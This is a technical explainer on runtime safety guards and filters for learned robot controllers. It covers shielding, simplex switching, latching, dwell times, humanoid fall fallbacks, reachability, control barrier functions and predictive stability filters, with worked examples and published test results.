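Foo's slides claim that the advanced controller can usually stabilise the system from fewer states than the baseline controller can, so the guard does not restrict it. This may not be true of learned walking policies. A running robot passes through many states from which a controller designed only for standing could not save it, so a guard with that backup would prevent the robot from running.

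### Checking the backup while the robot runs

An engineer can calculate the recoverable set of the one-line robot by hand, but not that of a humanoid with 58 joint states. At each step, though, the guard only has to check whether one particular state is recoverable, and it can do this by simulating the backup controller from that state.

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, built a guard that does this at every step:

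1. Simulate the policy's action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches a set that is forward invariant under the backup, without leaving its limits on the way, carry out the policy's action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the backup's action.

The proof is by induction. If the current state is recoverable, the guard uses the policy's action only when the next state is also recoverable. Otherwise the backup acts, and the next state is recoverable because the backup can continue from there to the invariant set. A robot that starts in a recoverable state therefore never leaves the recoverable set. If the simulation takes too long, the guard can treat the next state as unrecoverable and use the backup without losing the guarantee.

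For the one-line robot, the leans within 1 can serve as the invariant set, because the backup reduces any of them to at most 0.6. If the guard simulates five steps with the worst pushes, it classifies leans up to 3.09 as recoverable. With 20 steps, this limit rises to 4.41, close to the full 4.5. A longer simulation gives the policy more freedom but takes more computing time.

Bastani's backup consists of a recovery policy, which brings the robot close to rest, and a balancing controller, which keeps it there. Only the balancing controller needs a proof in advance. The recovery policy can be another neural network, because the guard checks it by simulation before relying on it. For a running robot, the recovery policy would slow it down and the balancing controller would keep it standing. The guard could then allow running, as long as the robot could always stop.

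Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart balancing a pole and used the running robot only as an illustration. The cart had to move right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. Both networks learned from 200-step runs, and the guard simulated the backup for up to 100 steps. Bastani used 100 random runs to estimate how far the cart travelled and the share of visited states that were within the limit.

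In runs of 200 steps, the policy stayed within the limit even without a guard. With the full guard, the cart also stayed within the limit but didn't travel as far. A guard without the recovery policy was also safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the balancing controller's invariant set. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, almost none of the states visited without a guard were within the limit, while both guarded versions stayed within it throughout.

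This shows that a guard can protect against a change that was absent from training, although the only change here was a longer run. The method assumes an exact model without disturbances. Bastani also calculated the balancing controller's invariant set from a polynomial approximation of the cart and pole, so the proof does not strictly apply to the simulated system. Bastani notes that the condition used for this set guarantees safety but not Lyapunov stability.

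### Doing without a proven backup

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to prove anything about the backup in advance. At each step, the backup generates a sequence of commands that starts with the policy's command. The guard simulates the sequence and checks that the robot would stay within its limits throughout, and also if it then repeated the last command forever. If the sequence passes, the guard stores it and the robot carries out its first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the robot continues with the sequence stored earlier.

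The robot therefore always has a safe plan if it starts with one and the guard's check is correct, even if neither controller is correct. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the policy keeps control at every step if its commands always leave a safe way out, the backup always finds one, and the guard accepts every safe sequence. The backup's quality therefore affects how often the guard interrupts the policy, but not whether the system is safe.

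In one simulation, seven robots started on a circle of radius 10 and had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 of each other. Mehmood and colleagues stopped the controllers' optimisation early so that they sometimes produced unsafe commands. At step 11, the backup proposed a sequence in which two robots' paths crossed. The guard rejected it and used the stored sequence, which kept the robots apart. In a harder test with 12 robots, the guard rejected ten proposals. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724.

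In another set of simulations, groups of F-16s flew towards each other across a circle. The backup controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system that had mostly been analysed for two aircraft. The guard had to keep all aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart. The table gives the smallest distance between any two aircraft.

| Number of aircraft | Collision-avoidance networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
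|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe too, but they made the aircraft take much larger detours. The guard intervened only as much as the 1,500-foot limit required.

The check must also be fast enough. For the seven robots, it took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, even with disturbances at every step. The F-16 simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the guard chose a new command every two seconds. If one processor simulated 15 aircraft in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds of future flight for each between commands. A real system might need several processors or a faster model. Otherwise, the guard would often have to fall back on the stored sequence.

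Stored sequences work well for robots that can stop safely and for aircraft that can fly in circles, but are much less suitable for a robot that has to balance, because the robot carries out the stored commands without correcting for new disturbances. On the one-line robot, uncorrected pushes of 0.1 can add up to an error of 2.6 after ten steps, and no constant final command can keep it upright. Mehmood and colleagues suggest ending the sequence in a region where a controller is known to be stable. A balancing robot would then still need a proven balancing controller, as in Bastani's design.

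### Safe but never settled

A guard that returns control to the policy can keep a robot safe without ever letting it settle. Suppose the one-line robot's policy has a fault and always outputs +1. The guard allows this command whenever the lean is at most 2.83 and runs the backup otherwise. Starting upright and without any pushes, the lean goes through these values:

$$0,\ 1,\ 2.2,\ 3.64,\ 3.37,\ 3.04,\ 2.65,\ 4.18,\ 4.02,\ 3.82,\ \dots$$

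At a lean of 3.64, the guard blocks the policy and the backup brakes for three steps. This reduces the lean to 2.65, so the guard returns control to the policy, which immediately pushes the robot to 4.18. The lean then wanders between about 2.4 and 4.4 forever. It can't settle at any value in this range, because the policy always increases the lean and the backup always reduces it.

The backup could have brought the robot upright if the guard had let it finish. The guards designed by Bastani and by Mehmood and colleagues return control to the policy as soon as it is safe. This is useful when a policy makes occasional mistakes. In the 12-robot test, for instance, all the robots reached their targets despite ten interventions. But if the policy keeps making mistakes, returning control early prevents the robot from settling.

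Waiting longer does not solve the problem. If the guard returns control only when the lean is below 0.5, the robot rocks between about 0.25 and 4.4. The swings are larger than before because the policy starts each one from a more upright position.

A guard can also enforce a deadline for recovery. Maderbacher and colleagues' method supports requirements such as "whenever the lean exceeds 2, it must fall below 1 within ten steps". The wandering robot would violate this, since its lean never falls below 2.3 even with pushes. The guard would have to leave the backup in control for longer to meet the requirement. The robot would then recover from each excursion, but the policy could still start another.

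The guard can make the robot settle by *latching*, which means the backup keeps control after the first intervention. In the example, the backup takes over at 3.64 and brings the lean within 0.1 after ten steps. Under continuing pushes of up to 0.1, the lean eventually settles within 0.2. But the robot also stops doing its job, even if the policy made only one mistake.

*Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (Heydari Shahna, 2025) uses a latching guard on a 6,000 kg wheeled machine. A neural network normally controls the wheels. If a disturbance pushes the machine's performance below a set threshold, the guard switches to a robust adaptive controller and stays on it for the rest of the operating cycle. The machine then responds more slowly. A separate safety layer shuts it down if the disturbance is too strong for either controller.

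Heydari Shahna had the machine follow a circular path and an S-shaped one, testing the network under normal conditions, the robust controller under disturbances, and the switch between them under disturbances. Heydari Shahna reports that the combination made the machine available more of the time. The results come from the designer's own tests. *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (Heydari Shahna and Mattila, 2025), the paper behind this part of the thesis, also describes the switch as a response to poor performance. An assessor should ask for evidence that the robust controller can recover from every state in which the switch may happen, because a performance threshold isn't automatically the edge of a recoverable set.

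The integrator usually decides whether the guard latches, but someone must also decide who may reset it. If an operator restarts a faulty policy without finding the cause, the robot repeats the same cycle, only more slowly. One compromise is to return control to the policy after isolated interventions and latch after, say, three in an hour. The policy's trainers can also use the log of interventions as a list of failures to investigate.

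### How switching can make two stable controllers unstable

The wandering robot's policy would have toppled it without the guard. But a robot can also become unstable when the policy and the backup are both stable. This can happen to a robot with two joints, but not to the one-line robot when the guard switches between stable linear controllers, because each of them reduces $|x|$ at every step.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the two joints' deviations from their targets. The policy and the backup change them as follows:

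| Controller | Next value of $a$ | Next value of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | $2b$ | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | $2a$ |

Either controller alone brings both deviations to zero within two steps. For example, the policy takes the robot from $(a,b) = (0,1)$ to $(2,0)$ and then to $(0,0)$. The deviation doubles before it disappears. If the guard switches at every step, the robot never gets to the part where the deviation disappears. Starting at $(1,0)$ with the backup, it goes through

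$$(1,0) \to (0,2) \to (4,0) \to (0,8) \to \dots$$

Lyapunov functions show why proving each controller stable on its own does not guarantee stability when the guard switches between them. Under the policy, $V_1 = |a| + 4|b|$ at least halves at every step, and under the backup, $V_2 = 4|a| + |b|$ does the same. But each switch also changes which function applies, and the new one can be up to four times as large as the old one. Running each controller for only one step does not shrink the functions enough to offset this increase.

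A *minimum dwell time* requires each controller to stay in control for a certain number of steps before the next switch. Suppose each function shrinks by a factor of $\lambda < 1$ per step and a switch increases the value by at most a factor of $\mu$. After $\tau$ steps and one switch, the value has changed by at most a factor of $\mu\lambda^\tau$. The closed loop is stable if this is below one, which means

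$$\tau > \frac{\ln \mu}{\ln(1/\lambda)}$$

In the example, $\mu = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, so three steps are enough. Two would also be enough, because either controller reaches zero in that time, but the formula uses only the worst-case factors.

A safety guard can't always follow this rule, because it may have to stop the policy immediately, but it can compensate by keeping the backup in control for longer. If the guard intervenes after the policy has run for only one step, a full cycle contains two switches, one step of the policy and $\tau$ steps of the backup. Over that cycle, the value is multiplied by at most $\mu^2\lambda^{\tau+1}$, or $16 \cdot 0.5^{\tau+1}$, which is below one if the backup runs for at least four steps.

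A minimum dwell time is useful only if both controllers are stable. It would not help the one-line robot whose policy always outputs +1, because that policy would topple the robot if it ran long enough. If the policy's trainers provide no proof of stability, the integrator can't calculate a dwell time that guarantees the robot will settle. In that case, a latch is simpler because it allows only one switch.

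If a single Lyapunov function decreases under both controllers, the guard can switch between them any number of times without losing stability. The trainers could look for a policy that decreases the backup's Lyapunov function. Proving that a large network always does this is as hard as proving that the policy is stable, but a guard can check for the decrease at each step and block actions that violate it.

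### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

For many machines, including Heydari Shahna's wheeled machine, the last backup is to switch off the power. But a humanoid needs its motors to stand, so cutting the power can create a new danger. Michele Silva, who works for a functional safety engineering firm, told the Wall Street Journal, in a report that Mint republished, that a humanoid could fall over and crush someone if it lost power. Some humanoids weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kg).

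The guard on such a robot therefore needs its own stabilising controller. If the robot can't keep standing, the backup can make it sit or kneel or, if there is no time for that, control how it falls. Each fallback needs different parts of the robot to be working and supports a different claim.

| Fallback | What must keep working | What the supplier can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Keep balancing | balance sensors, leg motors, computer and battery | the robot stays upright from every state in a given recoverable set |
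| Sit or kneel, then switch off | the same parts until the robot is down | it reaches a posture that it can hold without power within a stated time |
| Fall in a controlled way | enough motors to influence the fall | it lands within a stated area, but doesn't stay upright |

The guard has to choose a fallback while that fallback can still work. A running robot may be unable to stop on one foot but still able to sit down after two more steps. Each fallback works from its own set of starting states, and damage can shrink all of these sets. A guard that uses sets calculated for an undamaged robot may choose the wrong fallback after a knee fails.

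By its third generation, Digit, a humanoid robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, which introduced a new cause of falls. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that the robot would fall if there were communication problems with this controller.

Agility Robotics says it then put a safety controller on the robot itself, separate from the main control system, and added a *category 1 stop*. As Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains, the motors keep their power while the machine slows down and lose it only afterwards. For a legged robot, this is enough to prevent a fall only if the robot ends up in a posture it can hold without power. The company acknowledges that these measures did not guarantee the safety of people nearby, and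 the robots it has deployed work behind barriers.

The company designed its newest model, Digit 5, to work without them. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports the company's claim that the robot uses sensors and AI to detect people and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The company plans to give customers early access in the first half of 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*.

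These are company claims, and they mostly concern how the robot reacts to people. Sitting down when someone approaches doesn't show that a robot can sit down safely after a stumble. Claims Journal also reports more than 65,000 operating hours for the company's robots, but this doesn't give a failure rate without the number of falls. The report notes that humanoids with legs are still less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels.

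The German company Neura Robotics makes a similar claim about falling. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that its 176-pound humanoid, 4NE1, tries to regain its balance if it detects a problem such as an unresponsive knee joint. If it can't, he said, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This would keep the fall within a small area, but the report includes no test results. A buyer would need to know which joints can fail, at what walking speed, and how far from its feet the robot lands.

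The G1's deliberate falls in *FAITH* provide some evidence that learned controllers can perform such manoeuvres. The experiments were not an independent test, because the project's own researchers ran them, and a few successful falls do not show how large the controller's recoverable set is. Bastani tested a learned recovery policy as part of a guard, but only on the simulated cart and pole.

An independent tester could trigger the backup at random moments while the robot walks, turns and carries loads. The backup should succeed from every state the guard classifies as recoverable. If it succeeds in all of 300 independent trials from such states, its failure rate under those conditions is at most about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The tester should also count how often the guard intervenes when the policy would have recovered by itself. The policy's developer can estimate this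 by replaying the same states in simulation.

Some trials should include the faults the backup is meant to handle. The tester can crash the policy's software, interrupt the radio link or disable a knee motor while the robot is on a safety harness. ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that need power to stay upright, is still in preparation, so for now the buyer and supplier have to agree on the list of faults themselves.

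## Guards that correct the policy's actions

A switching guard may replace the policy's command with a very different one when a small change would have been enough. For example, the one-line robot falls if its lean exceeds 5. At a lean of 4, the switching guard blocked the policy's command of 0.2 and braked with full force, −1. Any command from −1 to −0.4 would have kept the lean within the recoverable limit of 4.5. A safety filter would output −0.4, the acceptable command closest to the policy's.

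Engineers have three main ways to work out which commands are acceptable. They can compute the set of safe states before the robot runs, limit how quickly the robot may approach the edge of a known safe set, or have the robot plan a way back to safety at every step.

### Computing the safe set in advance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability models safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance that pushes in the most harmful way possible. Rufus Isaacs, who studied such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, replaced the question of who wins with a measure of how close the robot comes to its limits if both sides play as well as they can.

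The designer starts with a margin $g(x)$, which is positive within the limits and negative outside them. For the one-line robot, $g(x) = 5 - |x|$. A computer then works backwards from a final step $H$, starting with $V_H(x) = g(x)$:

$$V_k(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_u \min_w V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \Big\}$$

$V_k(x)$ is the smallest margin the robot will have from step $k$ onwards. The formula includes the current margin $g(x)$ because a robot that is outside its limits has failed, whatever it does next. As the computation goes further back in time, $V_k$ converges to a function $V$. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest set from which a controller could keep the robot within its limits forever.

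For the one-line robot, going one step back, full braking can keep the next lean within 5 despite the worst push if the current lean is at most $(5+0.9)/1.2$, or about 4.92. Going two steps back lowers this limit to 4.85, three steps lowers it to 4.79, and with more steps it approaches 4.5. The resulting set is the same as the backup's recoverable set because the backup brakes as hard as the motor allows. For a robot with a weaker backup, a reachability calculation would give a larger set than the backup's.

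While the robot runs, the filter only has to look up $V$. It solves

$$\min_u \|u - \pi(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_w V\big(f(x,u,w)\big) \ge 0$$

The original version of the filter switches to the safest command whenever the policy's command fails the test. Hsu and colleagues warn that if the policy keeps issuing commands that would take the robot out of the safe set, these intermittent overrides can make the robot move erratically. Choosing the acceptable command closest to the policy's command avoids some of this erratic movement.

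The method requires a model of the robot and a bound on the disturbances. It usually stores $V$ on a grid, so, like the grid check for Lyapunov functions, it struggles with many state variables. Hsu and colleagues give six continuous state variables as the practical limit for general nonlinear dynamics, which is enough for a simple model of a car but not for a humanoid.

### Limiting how fast the robot approaches the edge

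A designer who already knows some safe set, not necessarily the largest, can describe it with a function $h$ that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. This function is a *control barrier function* if, at every safe state, the motors can deliver a command that satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, such as $\alpha(h) = 2h$. The robot may approach the edge, but more and more slowly as it gets closer. On the edge the right-hand side is zero, so $h$ cannot decrease and the robot cannot cross it.

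Many robots have dynamics of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $g(x)$ is now a matrix that describes the effect of the motors. The condition is then linear in the command, and the filter solves

$$\min_u \|u - \pi(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve very quickly. With one condition and no motor limits, there is a formula for the solution. If the policy's command satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds the smallest correction that makes the command satisfy the condition.

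Suppose a small robot on a flat floor can move at any velocity, so $\dot x = u$. The obstacle is a disc of radius 1 centred at $(2,0)$, and $h(x) = \|x - (2,0)\|^2 - 1$. The policy $u = -x$ drives the robot straight towards the origin. At $(4,0)$, it commands a speed of 4 towards the disc. Since $h = 3$ and $\nabla h = (4,0)$, the condition with $\alpha(h) = 2h$ is $4u_1 + 6 \ge 0$, so the filter slows the robot to 1.5. With $\alpha(h) = 10h$, the filter would allow speeds up to 7.5 towards the disc and leave the command unchanged.

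Finding $h$ is difficult. The distance to the disc works here because the command sets the velocity directly. A robot with momentum needs an $h$ that also depends on its speed, or the guard may intervene too late for the robot to stop. Hsu and colleagues say that existing methods for constructing barrier functions tend to work only for restricted classes of robots and scale poorly. The reachability function $V$ can itself serve as a barrier function where it is smooth, but then the six-variable limit applies again.

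The proof also assumes that the filter acts continuously. For a filter that updates every $\Delta t$ seconds, Hsu and colleagues require $\alpha(h) < h/\Delta t$, so that $h$ can't drop below zero before the next update. At 50 updates a second, the slope of $\alpha$ has to be less than 50. Their calculation treats $\dot h$ as constant between updates, so a builder should leave some margin.

### Planning a way back at every step

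A predictive filter needs neither $V$ nor a barrier function for the whole safe set. The designer supplies only a small *terminal set*, in which a known controller can keep the robot forever. At each step, the filter looks for a sequence of commands $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - \pi(x)\|^2$$

subject to three conditions: the predicted states follow the model from the current state, they and the commands stay within their limits, and the last predicted state lies in the terminal set. The robot carries out $u_0$ and the filter plans again.

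The proof reuses the previous plan. After the robot carries out the first command, the remaining commands still lead to the terminal set. Adding one command from the terminal controller makes the plan full length again, so the filter has a solution at the next step. By induction, the filter always has a solution if it had one at the start and the model is exact.

In this example, the one-line robot receives no pushes, and the terminal set contains the leans between −1 and 1. At a lean of 2, the policy outputs +1, which would increase the lean to 3.4. A filter that plans five commands ahead has four left for braking after the first. Four steps of full braking can bring a lean of at most 3.07 back to 1, so the filter reduces the policy's command from 1 to 0.67. A filter that planned 20 commands ahead would leave the command unchanged, but the computer would have to solve a larger problem in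 the same time.

Pushes make the robot deviate from its plan, so *tube* methods combine the plan with a tracking controller and leave a margin for the deviation. If the one-line robot corrects deviations with its usual gain of −0.7, it stays within 0.2 of the plan. The filter must therefore plan with a limit of 4.8 instead of 5 and commands of at most 0.86, because the tracking controller may use the other 0.14. Similar calculations shrink the terminal set. Hsu and colleagues note that the optimisation can become very demanding for robots with many state variables and complex constraints.

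### The case for separating safety from performance

All three filters work without information about the policy's task. Hsu and colleagues therefore argue that one team can build the filter without considering the task, while another builds the policy without considering safety. Their argument concerns a perfect filter, which changes a command only if that command could take the robot out of the largest safe set.

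Let $J$ be the cost of doing the task, in time or energy for example. The obvious approach is to look for the policy with the lowest $J$ among all policies that keep the robot safe. The alternative is to put the perfect filter, $\phi$, behind the policy and look for the lowest cost among all policies:

$$\min_{\pi}\ J(x_0, \pi) \ \text{ with } \pi \text{ safe} \qquad = \qquad \min_{\pi}\ J(x_0,\ \phi \text{ applied to } \pi)$$

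The two sides are equal. A policy that is always safe never takes the robot out of the largest safe set, so the perfect filter never changes its commands. The right-hand side is therefore at least as good as the left. The filter makes any policy safe, so the right-hand side can't be better than the left.

A strong argument for safety filters is that a team can reuse the same filter for a new task, and a robot whose actions are filtered can learn by trial and error without damaging itself. The filter's supplier is also clearly responsible for enforcing the limits, whatever the policy does.

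Nobody can compute a perfect filter for most robots. A real one blocks some safe commands, and how much this hurts performance depends on the task. A filter that keeps a robot motionless is perfectly safe. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the exit ramp because they couldn't find a safe gap in fairly busy traffic.

A more important limitation is that the search for the best policy on the equation's right-hand side takes place *with the filter running*, so the equation doesn't guarantee that a policy designed without the filter will still work behind it. The G1's oscillation near the ball is an example of this problem. Hsu and colleagues also discuss policies that take the filter into account, and describe them as relaxing the separation between safety and performance.

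A robot can lose stability even with a correct safety filter. The filter's supplier proves that the robot stays safe, and the policy's trainers prove that it reaches its target without the filter. Neither proof shows that the robot reaches its target with the filter.

### A safe robot that never arrives

The robot on the flat floor is a simple example of what goes wrong. Its policy is now $u = -Kx$ with $K = \mathrm{diag}(k_1, k_2)$, so the robot approaches the origin at rate $k_1$ along the horizontal axis and $k_2$ along the vertical one. For any positive $k_1$ and $k_2$, the policy alone brings the robot to the origin from every starting point. The filter uses the same $h$ as before and keeps the robot out of the disc for any policy.

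In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres and colleagues prove exactly where such a filter can create undesired equilibria. These lie only on the edge of the safe set, at points $x_*$ where

$$f(x_*) + g(x_*)\pi(x_*) = \delta\, g(x_*)\,G^{-1}g(x_*)^\top \nabla h(x_*) \quad \text{for some } \delta < 0$$

The matrix $G$ sets how much the filter penalises corrections in different directions. In the optimisation problem above, the penalty is the same in every direction. For this robot, the equation then means that the policy's velocity points into the disc at right angles to its edge. The filter cancels all of that velocity, and the robot stops.

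With $K = \mathrm{diag}(1,1)$, this happens only at $(3,0)$, the point of the disc furthest from the origin. To see whether the robot gets stuck there, let $\theta$ be its angle around the disc, measured from $(3,0)$. On the edge, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the disc and leaves the part along the edge, so

$$\dot\theta = \sin\theta\,\big(2k_1 + (k_1 - k_2)\cos\theta\big)$$

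For equal gains of 1, this is $\dot\theta = 2\sin\theta$. The angle grows from any value other than zero, so the robot slides round the disc to 120 degrees, where its path to the origin is clear. The point $(3,0)$ is a *saddle*, which attracts the robot along the horizontal axis to the right of the disc and repels it in the other directions. A robot that starts exactly on that axis stops at $(3,0)$, but almost any disturbance frees it. If it is off the axis by 0.01 radians, the angle grows to about 1 radian within three seconds.

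With $K = \mathrm{diag}(1,4)$, the equation becomes $\dot\theta = \sin\theta\,(2 - 3\cos\theta)$. The angle now shrinks when $\cos\theta > 2/3$, or within about 48 degrees of $(3,0)$. A robot that touches the edge there slides to $(3,0)$ and stays. To free it, someone would have to move it about 0.84 along the edge. The policy corrects vertical errors four times as fast as horizontal ones, so it pulls the robot towards the horizontal axis, right behind the obstacle.

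Robots that start far from the axis can also get trapped. From $(4,3)$, the policy with equal gains drives the robot straight to the origin, missing the disc by 0.2. The other policy drives it along a curve that hits the disc at about 42 degrees, and the robot ends up at $(3,0)$. Yet both policies are stable without the filter, and in both cases the filter keeps the robot out of the disc, as guaranteed.

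| Policy gains | Cost of corrections | Where the filter can stop the robot | From (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | equal in all directions | saddle at (3, 0) | reaches the origin |
| diag(1, 4) | equal in all directions | attracting point at (3, 0), saddles at (2.67, ±0.75) | stops at (3, 0) |
| diag(4, 1) | equal in all directions | saddle at (3, 0) | reaches the origin |
| diag(1, 4) | vertical corrections cost a quarter as much | saddle at (3, 0) | reaches the origin |

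The third row shows why the trap is hard to find by studying the policy alone. The gains (1, 4) and (4, 1) give the same two eigenvalues, the numbers that determine the convergence rates, but only the policy with gains (1, 4) gets stuck. Mestres and colleagues prove that, for robots of this kind, any two negative eigenvalues are shared by a policy with an attracting undesired equilibrium and another with only a saddle.

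The last row shows a remedy that changes the filter. If the filter penalizes vertical corrections less, it pushes the robot sideways as well as back, which is enough to move it round the disc. But the right penalties depend on the policy's gains, so the filter's supplier needs to know the policy. Changing $h$ or $\alpha$ doesn't help. Mestres and colleagues show that neither affects where the undesired equilibria are and that, for a large class of choices, neither affects which of them attract the robot.

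The filter cannot avoid the saddle either. Mestres and colleagues rely on an older result by Daniel Koditschek, which shows that no continuous controller can bring a robot to its target from every start while avoiding a bounded obstacle. Roughly, some starts lead the robot left and others right, and the controller has to fail somewhere between them. In the plane, if every undesired equilibrium either attracts or is a saddle, the saddles always outnumber the attracting ones by one, so the best possible result is a single saddle.

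The shape of the obstacle matters too. Mestres and colleagues construct a U-shaped obstacle and a robot with linear dynamics and one motor for which every stabilising linear policy gets stuck inside the U. A nonlinear policy might get out. They also show that a robot can get stuck without an obstacle in its way, using an example in which the safe set is a disc and the robot gets stuck on its edge. A filter is harmless if the safe set consists of all states with $V(x) \le c$ for a Lyapunov function $V$ of the policy, because the policy then never tries to leave the set and the filter never intervenes.

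Since the trap depends on both the policy and the filter, the integrator has to look for it. For a linear policy and a simple obstacle, the integrator can solve the equation above. For a neural network, the integrator can search the edge of the safe set for points where the filtered robot stops, then run trials that start near each one. The integrator can also easily add a run-time alarm that goes off if the robot has stood still for five seconds while the filter was correcting its commands. This alarm would miss a robot that keeps moving without getting anywhere.

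### Circling the obstacle and drifting away

The three-dimensional example adds a rotation to the disc example and replaces the disc with a forbidden ball of radius 1 centred at $(2,0,0)$. Without the filter, the robot approaches the origin at rate 1 along the first axis and at rate 6 across it, while rotating around that axis. The two saddles of the disc example become a circle on the ball's surface, with a radius of about 0.92. On this circle, the filter cancels the motion towards the origin but leaves the rotation, so the robot goes round once every 6.3 seconds and never gets there.

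The orbit exists for every choice of $h$ and $\alpha$, but the same calculation as for the disc shows that a small nudge along the surface makes the robot leave it. Depending on the direction of the nudge, the robot either escapes round the ball or slides to $(3,0,0)$, which attracts everything within about 66 degrees. In this example, the attracting point is a greater practical danger than the orbit.

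In the plane, a designer can rule out such orbits by choosing $\alpha(h) = ah$ with a large enough slope $a$. Mestres and colleagues prove that every bounded path then ends at an equilibrium. But a filter that updates 50 times a second needs a slope below 50. If the proof requires a slope of 50 or more, the designer must use a faster filter or give up one of the two guarantees.

A filter can also let the robot drift away without limit. Let $a$ be a robot's lean and $b$ the torque of its motor, which the command can only change gradually:

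$$\dot a = a + b, \qquad \dot b = u$$

The policy $u = -4a - 3b$ brings the robot upright from any start. Suppose we add a filter that protects the gearbox by keeping the torque above −1. The filter can always do this, so its proof is correct. But at a lean of 2, even a torque of −1 leaves the lean growing at a rate of 1, and it grows faster from there until the robot falls over.

No controller that respects the torque limit could save the robot from that start, so better training would not help. The mistake is in the safety claim, which limits the torque but not the lean. Mestres and colleagues prove that such limits exist for every linear system with fewer independent motors than state variables, which describes most robots near a resting posture. They also show that if the edge of the safe set is bounded, as it is for a disc, a steep enough $\alpha$ keeps the robot within a bounded region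 from any bounded set of safe starts.

### Requiring progress as well as safety

The filters described so far keep the robot out of danger but don't require it to make progress toward its target. Adding a Lyapunov condition makes the filter also correct commands that would stop the robot from approaching the target. Mestres and colleagues point out that some one-step barrier filters with this condition create undesired equilibria inside the safe set as well as on its edge. Two papers from 2024 add the condition to a predictive filter instead.

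Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, give each plan a cost that adds up how far the robot will be from its target:

$$J = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i, u_i) + V_f(x_N)$$

The term $\ell$ is zero at the target and grows with the distance from it, and $V_f$ accounts for the cost after the end of the plan. The filter still chooses the plan whose first command is closest to the policy's, but only among plans that cost no more than a budget. After each step, it sets the next budget to

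$$J_B(k+1) = V(k) - \zeta\,\ell(x_k, u_k), \qquad 0 < \zeta_{\min} \le \zeta \le 1$$

where $V(k)$ is the cost of the plan it has just used. A plan within this budget always exists under the paper's standard design. The robot can keep the rest of the old plan and add a command from the terminal controller, and this costs at most $V(k) - \ell(x_k,u_k)$.

The plan's cost now acts as a Lyapunov function that falls by at least $\zeta_{\min}\ell$ at every step, so the robot must approach its target, and the policy can only influence how the robot gets there. With $\zeta = 1$ the robot must progress quickly, while a small $\zeta$ leaves the policy more freedom.

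Such a filter would free the robot behind the disc, provided its plan is long enough to get round the disc. Suppose $\ell$ is the squared distance to the origin, so that each step at $(3,0)$ costs 9, and the cheapest plan round the disc costs 100. With a starting budget of 145 and $\zeta = 0.1$, the cost has to fall by 0.9 at every step, so the robot can wait at $(3,0)$ for at most 50 steps. Koditschek's result does not rule this out, because the filter stores a plan that goes round one side and is not a continuous function of the position alone.

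Milios and colleagues prove two levels of stability. In the weaker one, which they call bounded convergence, the budget depends only on where the robot started. The robot eventually settles, but if it passes through its target early with some budget left, the policy may move it away again. In the stronger one, uniform asymptotic stability, the budget also depends on the robot's current state, so a robot that reaches its target has to stay there. The weaker version can be useful for collecting training data, because the policy can explore and the robot still ends each run at the same place.

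They tested the weaker version in a simulation of a human-driven car that changes lanes twice. The car's linearised model had six state variables, and the filter planned ahead 30 steps of 0.02 seconds each. For the first five seconds, the filter passed on the driver's steering, including some harsh movements. After that, the driver's commands would have made the car unstable, and the filter corrected them just enough to bring the car back to its reference path.

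The proof assumes an exact model and no disturbances, although Milios and colleagues explain how a tube could be added. Didier, Zanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive stability filters for nonlinear dynamical systems affected by disturbances*, allow disturbances from a known, bounded set and plan with tightened limits. Instead of using a budget, they compare each new plan with a stored one and require its cost at the next predicted state to be lower by at least $(1-\rho)\,\ell$, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. They prove input-to-state stability for the robot's state together with the stored plan.

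The proof by Didier and colleagues lets the filter use any plan that meets the conditions, not just the best one, so the computer can stop searching early. However, the robot has to determine the disturbance after every step, which requires an accurate model and good measurements. Didier and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that had to keep its lane.

These filters handle the disc example well, because they guarantee progress whatever the policy outputs. It is less clear that they would work for a humanoid, because the evidence comes from simulated cars, which have few state variables and don't make and break contact with the ground at every step. The designer also has to supply a stabilising terminal controller and decide where the robot should settle. The filter depends on that target, so its supplier can no longer design it without considering the task.

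### When no safe plan exists

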